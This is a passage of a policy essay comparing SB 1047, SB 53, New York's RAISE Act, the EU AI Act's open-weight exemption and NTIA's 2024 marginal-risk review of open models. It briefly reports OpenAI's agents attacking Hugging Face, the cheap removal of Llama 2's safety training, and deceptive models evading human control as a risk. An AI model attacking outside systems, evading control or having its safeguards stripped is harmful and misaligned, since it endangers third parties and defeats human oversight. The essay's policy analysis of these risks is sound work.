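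Supporters of the bill were also concerned about concentration of power. Senator Scott Wiener's office called the veto "a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations". Wiener and Bengio were worried about companies without oversight, and SB 1047 would probably have helped with that through audits and published protocols. Lofgren and Eshoo were worried about companies without competitors, a problem the bill might well have made worse for models above the threshold.

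### Newsom's reasons

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill selected models by their cost and training compute rather than by their actual risks. Smaller, specialised models might be "equally or even more dangerous", he wrote, so a law about the largest ones could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards "to even the most basic functions" performed by a large system, regardless of whether the system was used in high-risk environments, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

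Newsom had a fair point about size, which is an imperfect guide to what a model can do. His point about use is harder to reconcile with the bill's purpose. A rule based on use works well when a hospital adopts a diagnostic system, because the hospital is known and declares the use. But somebody who wants help with a weapon does not declare it, and a misaligned model can do harm before anyone has put it to use. His complaint about basic functions also made the bill sound more intrusive than it was. SB 1047 required a developer to address the risk of critical harms from its model, but did not set standards for each thing the model did. The blogger thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, summarised most of the required safeguards as having a policy, publishing it and following it.

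The two objections also call for opposite changes. The law should cover more small models if they can be just as dangerous as large ones, and fewer harmless functions if it overregulates them. A law based on use could in principle do both, but Newsom did not describe one.

Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe, and wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted" if Congress did not act. He disagreed with Lofgren and OpenAI, who wanted the federal government to take charge. He was much closer to Lofgren on the question of evidence. Her August letter and his veto message both refer to guarding against "demonstrable risks to public safety". The shared wording may be a coincidence, but he had clearly accepted that part of the critics' case.

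Twelve days earlier, at a conference run by the software company Salesforce, Newsom had said he was worried about the bill's "outsized impact" and "the chilling effect, particularly in the open source community", according to TechCrunch's *Governor Newsom on California AI bill SB 1047* (2024). Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He’s Concerned About ‘Chilling Effect’ of AI Bill* (2024) left out his mention of open source and presented the worry as one about AI development in general and California's competitiveness. "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that," he said at the same event.

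The remarks only partly fit the veto message. A rule based on use would put more of the burden on whoever deploys a model and less on whoever publishes its weights, which is roughly what Mozilla and its co-signatories had asked for. Newsom's concern about small, specialised models fits much less well, because many of them are fine-tuned versions of open models. Regulating those would chill the open-source community far more than SB 1047 would have.

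SB 53 is a better test of how much the size criterion mattered to Newsom, because it also selects models by training compute, at the same threshold of 10^26 operations, and he signed it. It differs from SB 1047 mainly in requiring much less of developers. This suggests that the weight of the duties, including their effect on open models, mattered more to the 2024 veto than his message indicated. His stated objection may still have been sincere, since a poorly aimed law does less harm if it mainly requires disclosure. He had also received advice from his own experts in the meantime.

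### What later laws kept

When Newsom announced the veto, he said he would work with Fei-Fei Li and other researchers on safeguards for AI. In June 2025, the resulting expert group recommended more disclosure, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents. Wiener rewrote SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, to reflect those recommendations, and Anthropic endorsed it.

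SB 53 places its strictest requirements on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenues above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. They must also send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally, a requirement that preserves part of SB 1047's protection against misalignment. Smaller companies that have trained such a model must still publish basic information about it and report serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days.

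SB 53 has no exemption for open weights, and making a model available for others to modify or copy counts as deploying it. But a company that publishes weights has no duty to control what other people make of them, and the security rules in the company's framework concern weights it has not released. If a criminal strips the safeguards from a published model for a few hundred dollars, SB 53 does not make the original developer responsible for the altered copy, whereas SB 1047 might have. SB 53 also does not prohibit the release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk.

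SB 53 looks a lot like the parts of SB 1047 that the earlier bill's opponents had praised. Lofgren and Eshoo had singled out the public computing cluster, the protection for whistleblowers and the public reporting requirements. All three survive in some form, though the cluster is only a plan that still needs money. SB 53 drops the audit, the shutdown duty and most of the financial threat. Newsom had written in 2024 that consequences for bad actors must be severe, but the maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company with the full set of duties. Under SB 1047, a first violation could have cost about $10 million for the cheapest model covered.

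Legislators in other states also took up the subject, in New York's RAISE Act and, in 2026, Illinois's SB 315. The RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 was closer to SB 1047 than SB 53 was. It barred large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which raised the same question about whether anyone could safely publish a dangerous model's weights. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that removed this prohibition and brought the text close to SB 53. New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours, and higher penalties for repeat violations.

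Two other California bills introduced in 2025 dealt with outside checks on AI. SB 813 would let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would be voluntary, but the 2025 text gave certified developers a defence against lawsuits over injury or property damage. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and meet independence standards, but it would not require developers to hire an auditor.

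| Measure | Open weights | Derivatives | Shutdown | Audits | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Covered, with a ban on release at unreasonable risk | Original developer responsible below a fine-tuning threshold | Required for copies the developer controls | Yearly, by an outsider | Penalties tied to training cost, plus damages |
| SB 53 | Covered, with no ban on release | No duty over other people's versions | None | None required | Up to $1 million per violation |
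| RAISE Act, as amended | Covered, with no ban on release | No duty over other people's versions | None | None required | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| SB 813, 2025 text | No separate rule | No general duty | None | Voluntary certification | Defence for certified developers |
| AB 1405, 2025 text | No separate rule | None | None | Rules for auditors only | No new liability for harm from models |

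SB 813 would have reversed SB 1047's approach to liability by offering developers protection in court in exchange for accepting scrutiny. That protection may be worth less to a company that publishes its model's weights. A certifier can examine the released model and test some likely alterations, but it cannot examine every version that other people will make later. If one of those versions caused harm, a court would have to decide whether the certificate still protected the developer.

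## The European Union's partial exemption for open models

California's SB 53 treats open and closed models almost the same, while the European Union's AI Act exempts companies that publish their model's weights from some paperwork if the model was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP of compute. Above that threshold, they have the same duties as companies that keep their weights private. Governments fought over the rules for these models in late 2023, when France, Germany and Italy tried to spare their own AI companies. France and Germany have since pushed for a higher threshold.

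### Which duties fall away

The AI Act regulates models separately from AI systems, the products people build with them. Article 2(12) exempts open-source systems from the whole Act, with some exceptions. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* lists these as high-risk systems (such as software for screening job applicants), systems that do something the Act prohibits, and systems covered by its transparency rules (such as chatbots that must tell users they are talking to a machine). The exemption is of little use to publishers of general-purpose models, because the Act covers those models in a separate chapter.

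In that chapter, the provider of a general-purpose model has four main duties, as the European Commission's *Article 53* sets out:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities, including how it trained and tested the model;
- tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content it used for training.

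The provider of an open model does not have to keep the documentation or inform the companies. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54* reproduces the paragraph that also exempts open-model providers outside the EU from appointing a representative there. To qualify, the provider must use a free and open-source licence that lets others access, use, modify and distribute the model. It must also publish the weights, architecture and information on how to use the model. It can keep the training data and code private.

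According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the exemption exists because open models help research and the European economy, and because publishing a model's weights and design already makes it fairly transparent. But weights do not reveal which books or newspapers the developer trained on, or whether the copyright owners had objected, so developers of open models must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

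Open models lose the exemption if they carry systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The term covers both misuse and misalignment, since the European Commission's examples include making chemical or biological weapons easier to develop, and the Act's preamble also mentions loss of control. The law presumes systemic risk when a model is trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent (European Commission, *Article 51*).

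Openness would be a poor reason to excuse such a model, because publishing the architecture does not stop anyone from using the model in a cyberattack, and publishing the weights lets an attacker work unsupervised. The provider of a model above the threshold therefore has all the ordinary duties plus those of Article 55. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) summarises the Article 55 duties as the four items in the table's last row.

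| Duty | Closed model, no systemic risk | Open model, no systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies building on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| EU representative, for foreign providers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
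| Adversarial testing, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

### The dispute of 2023

In autumn 2023, negotiators for the European Parliament, the member states and the Commission were making progress on a plan with stricter rules for more powerful models, then called foundation models. In November, France, Germany and Italy came out against it. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) attributed their change of mind to pressure from domestic AI companies and warned that it could endanger the whole Act. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany lobbied hardest.

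France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct with no sanctions at first, in a joint paper seen by Euractiv (2023). Companies of any size could choose whether to sign, but a code would bind those that did, according to The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*. Signatories would publish data sheets with their models' intended uses and the results of bias studies, according to Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models*.

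The governments argued that the risks lie in how people apply AI, not in the technology itself, according to Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation*. Newsom later gave a similar reason for vetoing SB 1047. In both cases, the argument is weak where people hide what they want a model for.

In this dispute, the argument about concentration of power was a case for European independence. American companies made most of the strongest models. Rules that Google could easily comply with might put a startup with a few dozen employees out of business, and European businesses and governments would then have to rent a basic technology from a handful of foreign firms. Mistral was a good example for this argument because it had just published the weights of its first model, which anyone could run without depending on an American company or on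 Mistral itself.

Safety researchers and civil society groups wanted binding rules. On 28 November, AI experts warned the German government that if the Act did not cover foundation models, "a weakened or failed AI Act would be regarded as a historic failure". Under the joint paper, nobody outside the companies would have checked whether they kept their promises. Critics also argued that small firms would suffer if model makers had no duties, because the burden would fall on the businesses that built products with the models, many of which were smaller than Mistral and had no means of inspecting the models.

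The critics had the better argument, at least about open models. The joint paper proposed relief for all foundation models, open or closed, so it did nothing to secure the openness that would have made Europeans independent. Three months later, Mistral released its strongest model so far without publishing the weights, and announced a partnership with Microsoft. Mistral still gave the American companies a European competitor, which had some value, but customers of that model depended on Mistral much as OpenAI's customers depend on OpenAI.

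The Commission proposed a compromise that kept the tiers but weakened the duties, and negotiators reached a deal that December. The deal included the code that the three governments wanted, but only as a way for companies to show that they comply with binding duties. Publishers of open models got an exemption, but it does not cover models that pose systemic risk.

### What counts as open, and what counts as charging

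The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 explain which licences qualify. The Commission bases its enforcement on them, but they do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

A licence fails the definition if it limits the model to research or non-commercial use, forbids redistribution, or requires a separate licence for particular commercial uses or for products with more than a certain number of users. Meta's Llama licences set such a limit at 700 million monthly users, so Llama probably does not qualify for the exemption even though its weights are open.

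The Commission is less consistent about safety. One paragraph of its guidelines calls for licences to allow unrestricted use, apart from rules on attribution and redistribution terms. A few paragraphs later, the Commission accepts proportionate terms against uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. It also lets a provider verify users before they download the model, provided the checks do not unfairly discriminate, for instance by country of origin. A provider can therefore take some precautions against misuse without losing the exemption. These precautions may not achieve much, since a criminal is unlikely to respect a licence and needs only one copy from somebody who passed the check.

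Charging for the model also ends the exemption, and the Commission interprets charging broadly. A provider is charging if it gives the model free to academics but not to businesses, sells support that the model needs to work, or offers the model only on its own website, where users must pay or see advertisements. Requiring users' personal data also counts, unless the provider needs the data strictly for security. But a company may sell optional support, extra tools or a premium version, as long as people can use the open model freely without them.

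A company that fails these tests can still publish its model and only has to complete the required documentation. The definition of openness therefore matters much less than the threshold for systemic risk.

### Who is responsible for a modified model

Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other.

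SB 1047's drafters started with a similar fraction and then replaced it with a fixed amount. The Commission chose a fraction because the same fine-tuning data takes more compute on a large model than on a small one. A business that exceeds the limit normally has to document only its own changes. But if the original model carried systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the new version does too, and the business must notify the Commission and take on the Article 55 duties.

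The Commission concedes that few modifications today are large enough to make the modifier a provider. Removing a model's safeguards takes a tiny fraction of the compute required, so the person who does it does not become one. The guidelines do not specify how far the original developer is responsible for such a copy, but they imply that it should at least plan for one. The Commission shifts responsibility for large modifications to the modifier because the original provider "cannot reasonably foresee" how they will change the risk, but a provider can clearly foresee that people will remove the refusals from published weights. For systemic-risk models, the EU seems to have come close to SB 1047's approach, in which the original developer remains responsible for tampering that takes little compute, though the AI Act lacks that bill's explicit ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable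 risk.

### The Code of Practice and Meta's refusal

The Code of Practice turns the Act's broad duties into specific steps. Independent experts prepared it, and the EU published it on 10 July 2025. According to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), it has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to systemic-risk models.

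The safety chapter does not ban open release. A company that signs it must write a framework for managing risk, decide in advance how much risk it would accept, and report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The company must always consider four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It must also protect the weights against theft, but only until it publishes them.

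The Code is more demanding about safeguards, which must suit the way the company releases the model and withstand attempts to get around them, including by fine-tuning. As with SB 1047's duty of care, this is hard to meet for open models that are safe only because they refuse harmful requests. A company can still comply when it publishes a model that would be harmless without those refusals.

PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported that Meta refused to sign the Code. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. He objected to overreach in general, not to the treatment of open weights. Still, Meta had published the weights of a model above 10^25 FLOP, so the requirement about fine-tuning would have affected it more than companies with closed models. Mistral,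 which also publishes weights, signed. This suggests that an open-model company can tolerate the Code, though signing does not show that Mistral could meet the requirements for a really dangerous model.

Refusing to sign the Code did not release Meta from any duty under the Act. A company that does not sign must show compliance by other means, for example by comparing its own measures with the Code's, and can expect more requests for information. When a company does sign, the Commission focuses on whether it follows the Code and may take its commitments into account when setting a fine. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 into compliance, and these include Meta's largest Llama 3 model.

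### Would Mistral Large 4 cross the threshold?

Mistral gives the size of Large 4 (October 2026) as 49 billion active parameters. At six operations per parameter and token, a model of that size reaches the threshold at

10^25 ÷ (6 × 49 × 10^9) ≈ 3.4 × 10^13 tokens,

or about 34 trillion. This is a lot of text, but not an unrealistic amount. The Commission's guidelines include two small language models that their developers trained on 36 trillion tokens, and with that much data a model of Large 4's size would come to 1.06 × 10^25 FLOP. Mistral does not appear to have published Large 4's training compute or token count, so outsiders cannot tell which side of the threshold it is on.

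Even a developer with all the figures might struggle to tell whether its model exceeds the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The guidelines accept estimates with an error of up to 30%, so a company that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP may have used slightly more than 10^25. Developers must also count the compute used to generate private training data, including samples they discard. Suppose a company trains a 49-billion-parameter model on 30 trillion tokens, which takes 8.8 × 10^24 FLOP. It also has a model of the same size generate 13 trillion tokens of candidate data and keeps only the best. Generating each token takes about two operations per parameter, so this adds 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP and pushes the total over the threshold. But if the company distils a larger model into a smaller one, the compute used to train the larger model does not count.

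Suppose that Large 4's licence and terms meet the conditions for openness. If Mistral had trained the model on 33 trillion tokens, the company would need a copyright policy and a training summary. With 35 trillion, it would also have to write the full documentation, test the model adversarially, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and meet the cybersecurity requirements. It would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model would cross the threshold, possibly before training began. Two trillion more tokens would make little difference to what the model could do, so in that sense the jump in duties is arbitrary, as with any such threshold.

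Mistral could then argue that Large 4 is less capable than the most advanced models and so does not carry systemic risk. The Commission compares a model with the current state of the art, so this argument becomes easier to make as other models improve. Mistral would have to provide evidence, such as benchmark scores, and the extra duties would apply while the Commission considered the argument. Citing the model's safeguards would not help, because the Commission regards safeguards as a way of managing systemic risk, not as proof that there is none.

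### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Shortly before that date, the unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

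The Commission can also tell a provider to recall a model, though a recall would not reach the copies of an open model that people already had. The early notification gives the Commission a chance to act before release, but the Act does not require a company to wait for approval.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as the 24th, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the 29th. According to Mondaq, developers of some of the most advanced models received requests about safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Other requests went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed training summaries nor taken part in informal talks with the Office. Releasing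 a model openly does not exempt a developer from this second kind of request, because the duties on copyright and training data also apply to open models.

In October, Arab 48 reported that the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, although it described the replies as about safety and security. The Commission had not named the companies, and the requests did not mean any of them had broken the law. By early December, there was still no sign of a fine or recall order against an open model.

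The threshold has not changed either. In 2025, France and Germany pushed to raise it to ease the burden on local companies, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025). Yoshua Bengio, who had supported SB 1047, also favoured revising it. The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation, and it listed a review among its priorities for 2026 (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). By April it had not committed to a change, although Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 FLOP in the coming months. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, took effect on 27 July. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems, but the duties on general-purpose models still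 apply (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026).

There is a good case for raising the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The Act defines systemic risk by comparison with the most advanced models, and that amount of compute was near the frontier in 2023 but is well behind it now. A higher threshold would also help smaller open-weight developers compete. But a model that can help someone build a weapon is still dangerous after a closed laboratory has made a better one. Its release would add little risk only if equally capable weights were already public. The Commission could raise the threshold and designate individual models below it that still looked dangerous. However, it gave low priority in 2026 to work on the criteria for systemic risk, and a unit of 36 people could not examine many models.

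## The US government's 2024 test of added risk from open models

The European Union relies mainly on training compute to decide which open models carry extra duties. In 2024 the US government tried to assess risk more directly, by asking how much danger publishing a model's weights adds to what already exists. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that did the work, found too little evidence to answer the question. It advised the government not to restrict open weights for now and to gather more evidence.

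### The order and the consultation

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe development of AI, on 30 October 2023. In section 4.6 he told the Commerce Department to consult the public, through NTIA, about "dual-use foundation models" with widely available weights, and then to report to him on their risks and benefits. The term meant models with at least tens of billions of parameters that were, or could easily be modified to be, very good at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

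Biden also used the order to require companies to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in SB 1047, and to share their safety test results. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, which ended the reporting requirement.

In February 2024, NTIA published a request for comments in the Federal Register, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), and gave the public a month to respond. It asked how long open models take to catch up with closed ones, whether anyone could regain control of published weights, and whether 10^26 operations would remain a useful threshold. NTIA's final report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), drew on 332 comments and two public events.

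Most commenters, including Meta, Microsoft, Mozilla and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, wanted NTIA to focus on marginal risk. They agreed much less about how far open models lagged behind closed ones. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, thought the gap was about 18 months, and the company Unlearn.AI put it at six to twelve months. Meta and EleutherAI doubted that anyone could give a reliable figure.

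OpenAI said it and Microsoft had cut off state-backed hackers who were using its models, which it could not have done if the hackers had their own copy of the weights. NTIA noted that these hackers had used closed models, so adversaries might keep doing so even when open ones are available.

### How to measure marginal risk

NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it passed three comparisons:

- **Closed models:** the risk must be greater when the weights are public.
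- **Existing tools:** it must be greater than the risk from search engines, other technology and smaller AI models.
- **Models already public:** a future release must add to what people can do with weights they have already downloaded. This comparison matters mainly for policies that restrict weights, since nobody can withdraw the old ones.

Much of the thinking behind the test came from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), who also took defences into account in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. In their method, an analyst identifies the threat and the likely attackers, assesses the risk and the defences that exist without open models, and looks for evidence that open models add to the risk. The analyst then considers how easily society could defend itself against the added risk and states the remaining assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies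 of misuse against these steps and found the risk analysis incomplete in six.

The method can produce very different results for different kinds of misuse. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the models too. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because anyone could fine-tune an open image model on a particular person and run it on a laptop.

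Neither they nor NTIA reduced the method to a formula, but the logic is roughly this:

added harm ≈ N × (p_open − p_other) × (1 − d) × H

Here N is the number of people who would try to cause the harm, p_open is their chance of success with the open model, and p_other is their chance with the best alternative. The share of otherwise successful attempts that outside defences stop is d, and H is the harm from one success. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people would try, that the model raises their chance from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000, and that defences stop half of the successes. The release then adds 0.1 expected attacks. If the model raised the chance to 3 in 100, it would add about 1.5. (A fuller version would let N grow too, since an easier method may tempt more people.)

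### A biological weapon as the test case

If a novice downloads an open language model for help making a dangerous pathogen, the model's refusals offer little protection. NTIA cited a team that removed the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200 without making the model less capable.

The novice could also use a search engine. Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies from early 2024 in which language models did not significantly improve access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet alone. NTIA went further, claiming that no current model, open or closed, helped more than what was already online. This claim was too confident, because NTIA also wrote that the comparison remained unclear and that earlier tests might not have covered every open model.

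With a closed model, the novice would have to find wording that gets around its refusals. Nobody knew how much harder this was than altering an open model, or how much the difference depended on the novice's skill. Even with perfect instructions, he would need materials, equipment and practical ability. If these are the main obstacles, better information adds little, but a model that could correct his mistakes in the laboratory might make up for some of the missing ability.

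| Quantity | What was known in July 2024 | What was unknown |
|---|---|---|
| People who would try | Legal bans deter some of them | Their number |
| Success with an open model | Test results for some released models | Results for the rest, and for future models |
| Success with a closed model | Users can get around refusals | How much harder this is than altering open weights |
| Success with a search engine | Two studies found no significant difference | Whether stronger models would change the result |
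| Defences | Weapons need materials, equipment and skill | How far a model could replace skill |

Biological design tools, models trained on data such as DNA or protein sequences, made the added risk even harder to estimate. A language model mostly repeats information that exists somewhere, whereas a design tool might produce something new, so comparing it with a search engine offers little reassurance. Some of these tools had only hundreds of millions of parameters, far too few to meet the order's definition. Developers who leave dangerous data out of training also can't be sure that others won't add it later. The Johns Hopkins center told NTIA that less than a month after the release of the design tool Evo, someone had fine-tuned it on the protein shells of viruses that infect humans.

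### Why NTIA chose monitoring

NTIA considered three policies. The government could restrict open weights, with measures ranging from a ban on publication to licences or gradual release. It could accept openness or promote it, for instance with subsidies. Or it could monitor the models and be ready to intervene.

In a fact sheet on 30 July 2024, NTIA (2024) presented its choice to monitor as support for making the key components of powerful models widely available. NTIA was more guarded in the report, writing that the evidence was insufficient to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be.

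NTIA argued that restricting open models would hinder the research that could supply the missing evidence. Restrictions might also drive developers abroad, and would achieve little if other countries kept publishing similar models. A hands-off policy would make it harder for officials to see a danger coming. Monitoring had drawbacks too, including the cost to taxpayers and the burden of disclosure on small companies. It also required skills the government lacked, and NTIA admitted that it could not yet monitor or respond to many of the risks.

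The programme was to run as a cycle. Agencies would first collect evidence from research, audits and tests, including tests of closed models, whose abilities open models tend to match later. For each risk, they would choose indicators, set a threshold for each and list possible responses. They would then compare the indicators with the thresholds and measure the "policymaking runway", the time open models take to match a new ability of the leading closed ones. If an indicator crossed its threshold, the government could restrict the open models' weights or respond in another way, such as by controlling laboratory materials.

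NTIA illustrated this with a grid for weapons, based on how much education a person would need to make a weapon with a model's help and how easily that person could buy the materials. Under the grid, the government would do nothing if the materials were heavily regulated and the work still took a master's degree, but it would restrict the model's weights once a hobbyist with a bachelor's degree could make the weapon. NTIA offered the grid only as an example and left the actual thresholds to specialists.

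### Competition and outside research

NTIA made more modest claims than many supporters of open models do about how open weights would affect concentration of power. It expected open weights to help businesses that build products on other companies' models, and to let startups compete with larger firms for customers. But it thought they were unlikely to much change who builds the most advanced models, because few organisations can afford the computing power. Meta alone expected to spend over $7 billion on AI chips in 2024, while the request for a national AI research resource was $2.6 billion over six years. NTIA also warned that open weights might make the market look more competitive than it was.

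This weakens the claim, common among SB 1047's opponents, that open models are the main check on the largest companies. Open models may well limit what those companies can charge or forbid. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) still listed how open weights affect market concentration as a key gap in the evidence.

The case for outside safety research was stronger. NTIA said that most useful testing of a model requires access to its weights, although thorough testing also requires more, such as training data. Academics had used Llama 2 to study how training on human feedback shapes a model's behaviour, which they could not have done as well through a company's website. NTIA also acknowledged that some developers might use open weights without regard for safety, which could start a race to the bottom.

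NTIA did not measure these benefits and the misuse risks on a common scale, and Kapoor and colleagues concede that their method cannot weigh one against the other. In effect, NTIA set a burden of proof, under which the government should consider intervening once the marginal risks "substantially outweigh" the marginal benefit. This rule favours publication when there is little evidence, as in 2024.

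### Misalignment in an endnote

The order's definition included models that evade human control, but NTIA limited its analysis of public-safety risks to weapons and cyberattacks. It dealt with loss of control mainly in an endnote, where it called the risk "as-yet speculative" because AI agents could not yet carry out complex tasks independently. It did say that people who alter an open model can give it more freedom to act than its developer intended.

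This view was defensible in July 2024 and was out of date two years later, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. But those agents ran on closed models under OpenAI's supervision, so the attack does not show that publishing weights makes a loss of control more likely.

The method also tends to exclude misalignment, because it counts only the risk that open release adds. If a deceptive model is equally dangerous whether its weights are public or private, the analysis leaves that danger out, however grave it is. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) exclude loss of control from their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* for this reason, having found no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.ai, which publishes open models, produced the framework jointly.

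This omission is hard to reconcile with Tse and colleagues' list of accidents, which includes flaws that spread from an open model to everything built on it. An unintended aim that nobody noticed before release would be such a flaw.

### Objections to the method

A test of marginal risk compares each model with a baseline that rises with every release. If each of twenty releases made a novice 10 percent more likely to succeed than the one before, no single release would look alarming, but together they would make success nearly seven times as likely. The *International AI Safety Report* calls this the "boiling frog" scenario.

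Something like it may already be happening. Before publishing its open model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tested it on the practical knowledge and troubleshooting that biological work requires. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), it scored just 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model, and open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. On NTIA's comparisons, then, publishing it added little. But the best models were also within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts, and the comparisons ignore that. (A test score is still not a weapon.)

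The usual remedy is to decide in advance how much total risk is tolerable. NTIA's weapons grid takes a similar approach, measuring what a person can do with a model's help rather than how much the model improves on the last one. Yet NTIA also made intervention depend on marginal risk, so a model could cross the grid's threshold and still go unrestricted because a similar one was already public. NTIA warned that the existence of unsafe models does not make it wise to publish another. A better reply is that stronger defences, such as tighter control of materials, can keep total risk down as models improve.

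Waiting for evidence is also dangerous because released weights can't be recalled. NTIA conceded that proof of a danger might come only after the model was public, and it relied on tests of closed models for early warning. This works if open models lag closed ones by longer than the government takes to react. Commenters put the lag at six to eighteen months, and SB 1047 took more than seven months just to get from introduction to veto. The warning is also of little use if the open model comes from a country outside American control. Tse and colleagues sensibly recommend that developers of open models treat test results as concerning at a lower level than closed developers do, but this depends on the developers choosing to do it.

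Restricting models without evidence also reduces research and competition, and the rule might miss its target. NTIA pointed out that people were making sexual images of children and of non-consenting adults with models well under 10 billion parameters, so restricting the large models covered by the order would not have affected one of the best-documented harms. A size limit could also miss capable models. Meta's Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters beat its Llama 2 model with 70 billion on several benchmarks.

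Supporters of restriction can answer that it need not mean a ban. A developer could give vetted researchers the weights first and publish them later, since it cannot recall them once they are public. NTIA listed gradual release as an option and accepted that narrow restrictions would have fewer downsides than broad ones. This seems a good argument for delaying the few models that are clearly ahead of anything public, but it is a poor one for restricting the rest, because people can already download something equivalent.

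### What became of the monitoring programme

The government has built part of the testing capacity. NTIA expected the US AI Safety Institute to test leading models before and after release. The institute made agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and tested some of their models before release. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. It has since tested open models as well, even as federal policy moved towards promoting them.

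Companies no longer have to report large training runs under the revoked order, so officials have lost one source of early warning. The government also does not appear to have published the set of risks, indicators and thresholds that NTIA recommended, or regular measurements of the runway. Without them, officials who test an open model and find it more dangerous than the last have no agreed point at which they should try to stop its release.

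## Whether to restrict open models when the leading ones are Chinese

When NTIA advised against restricting open weights in July 2024, Meta, an American company, was publishing some of the strongest open models, so a US rule could have blocked their release. By September 2026, most of the capable open models were Chinese. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists GLM 5.3 from Z.ai, Kimi K3 from Moonshot AI, V4.1-Flash from DeepSeek and Qwen3.8 from Alibaba. Congress cannot stop those companies from publishing, so a US ban would do little to keep such models from criminals, and it might leave the world's developers dependent on firms subject to Chinese law.

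### From promotion to talk of a ban

The Trump administration began by promoting open models. In *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, the White House let developers decide whether to release their weights, but told federal agencies to create favourable conditions for those that did. It reasoned that startups need models they can adapt without depending on one supplier, and that many businesses and agencies hold data they cannot send to outside companies. It also expected open models to become world standards in some fields, and wanted the leading ones to be American. It directed NTIA, which a year earlier had proposed monitoring open models for danger, to help small businesses adopt them.

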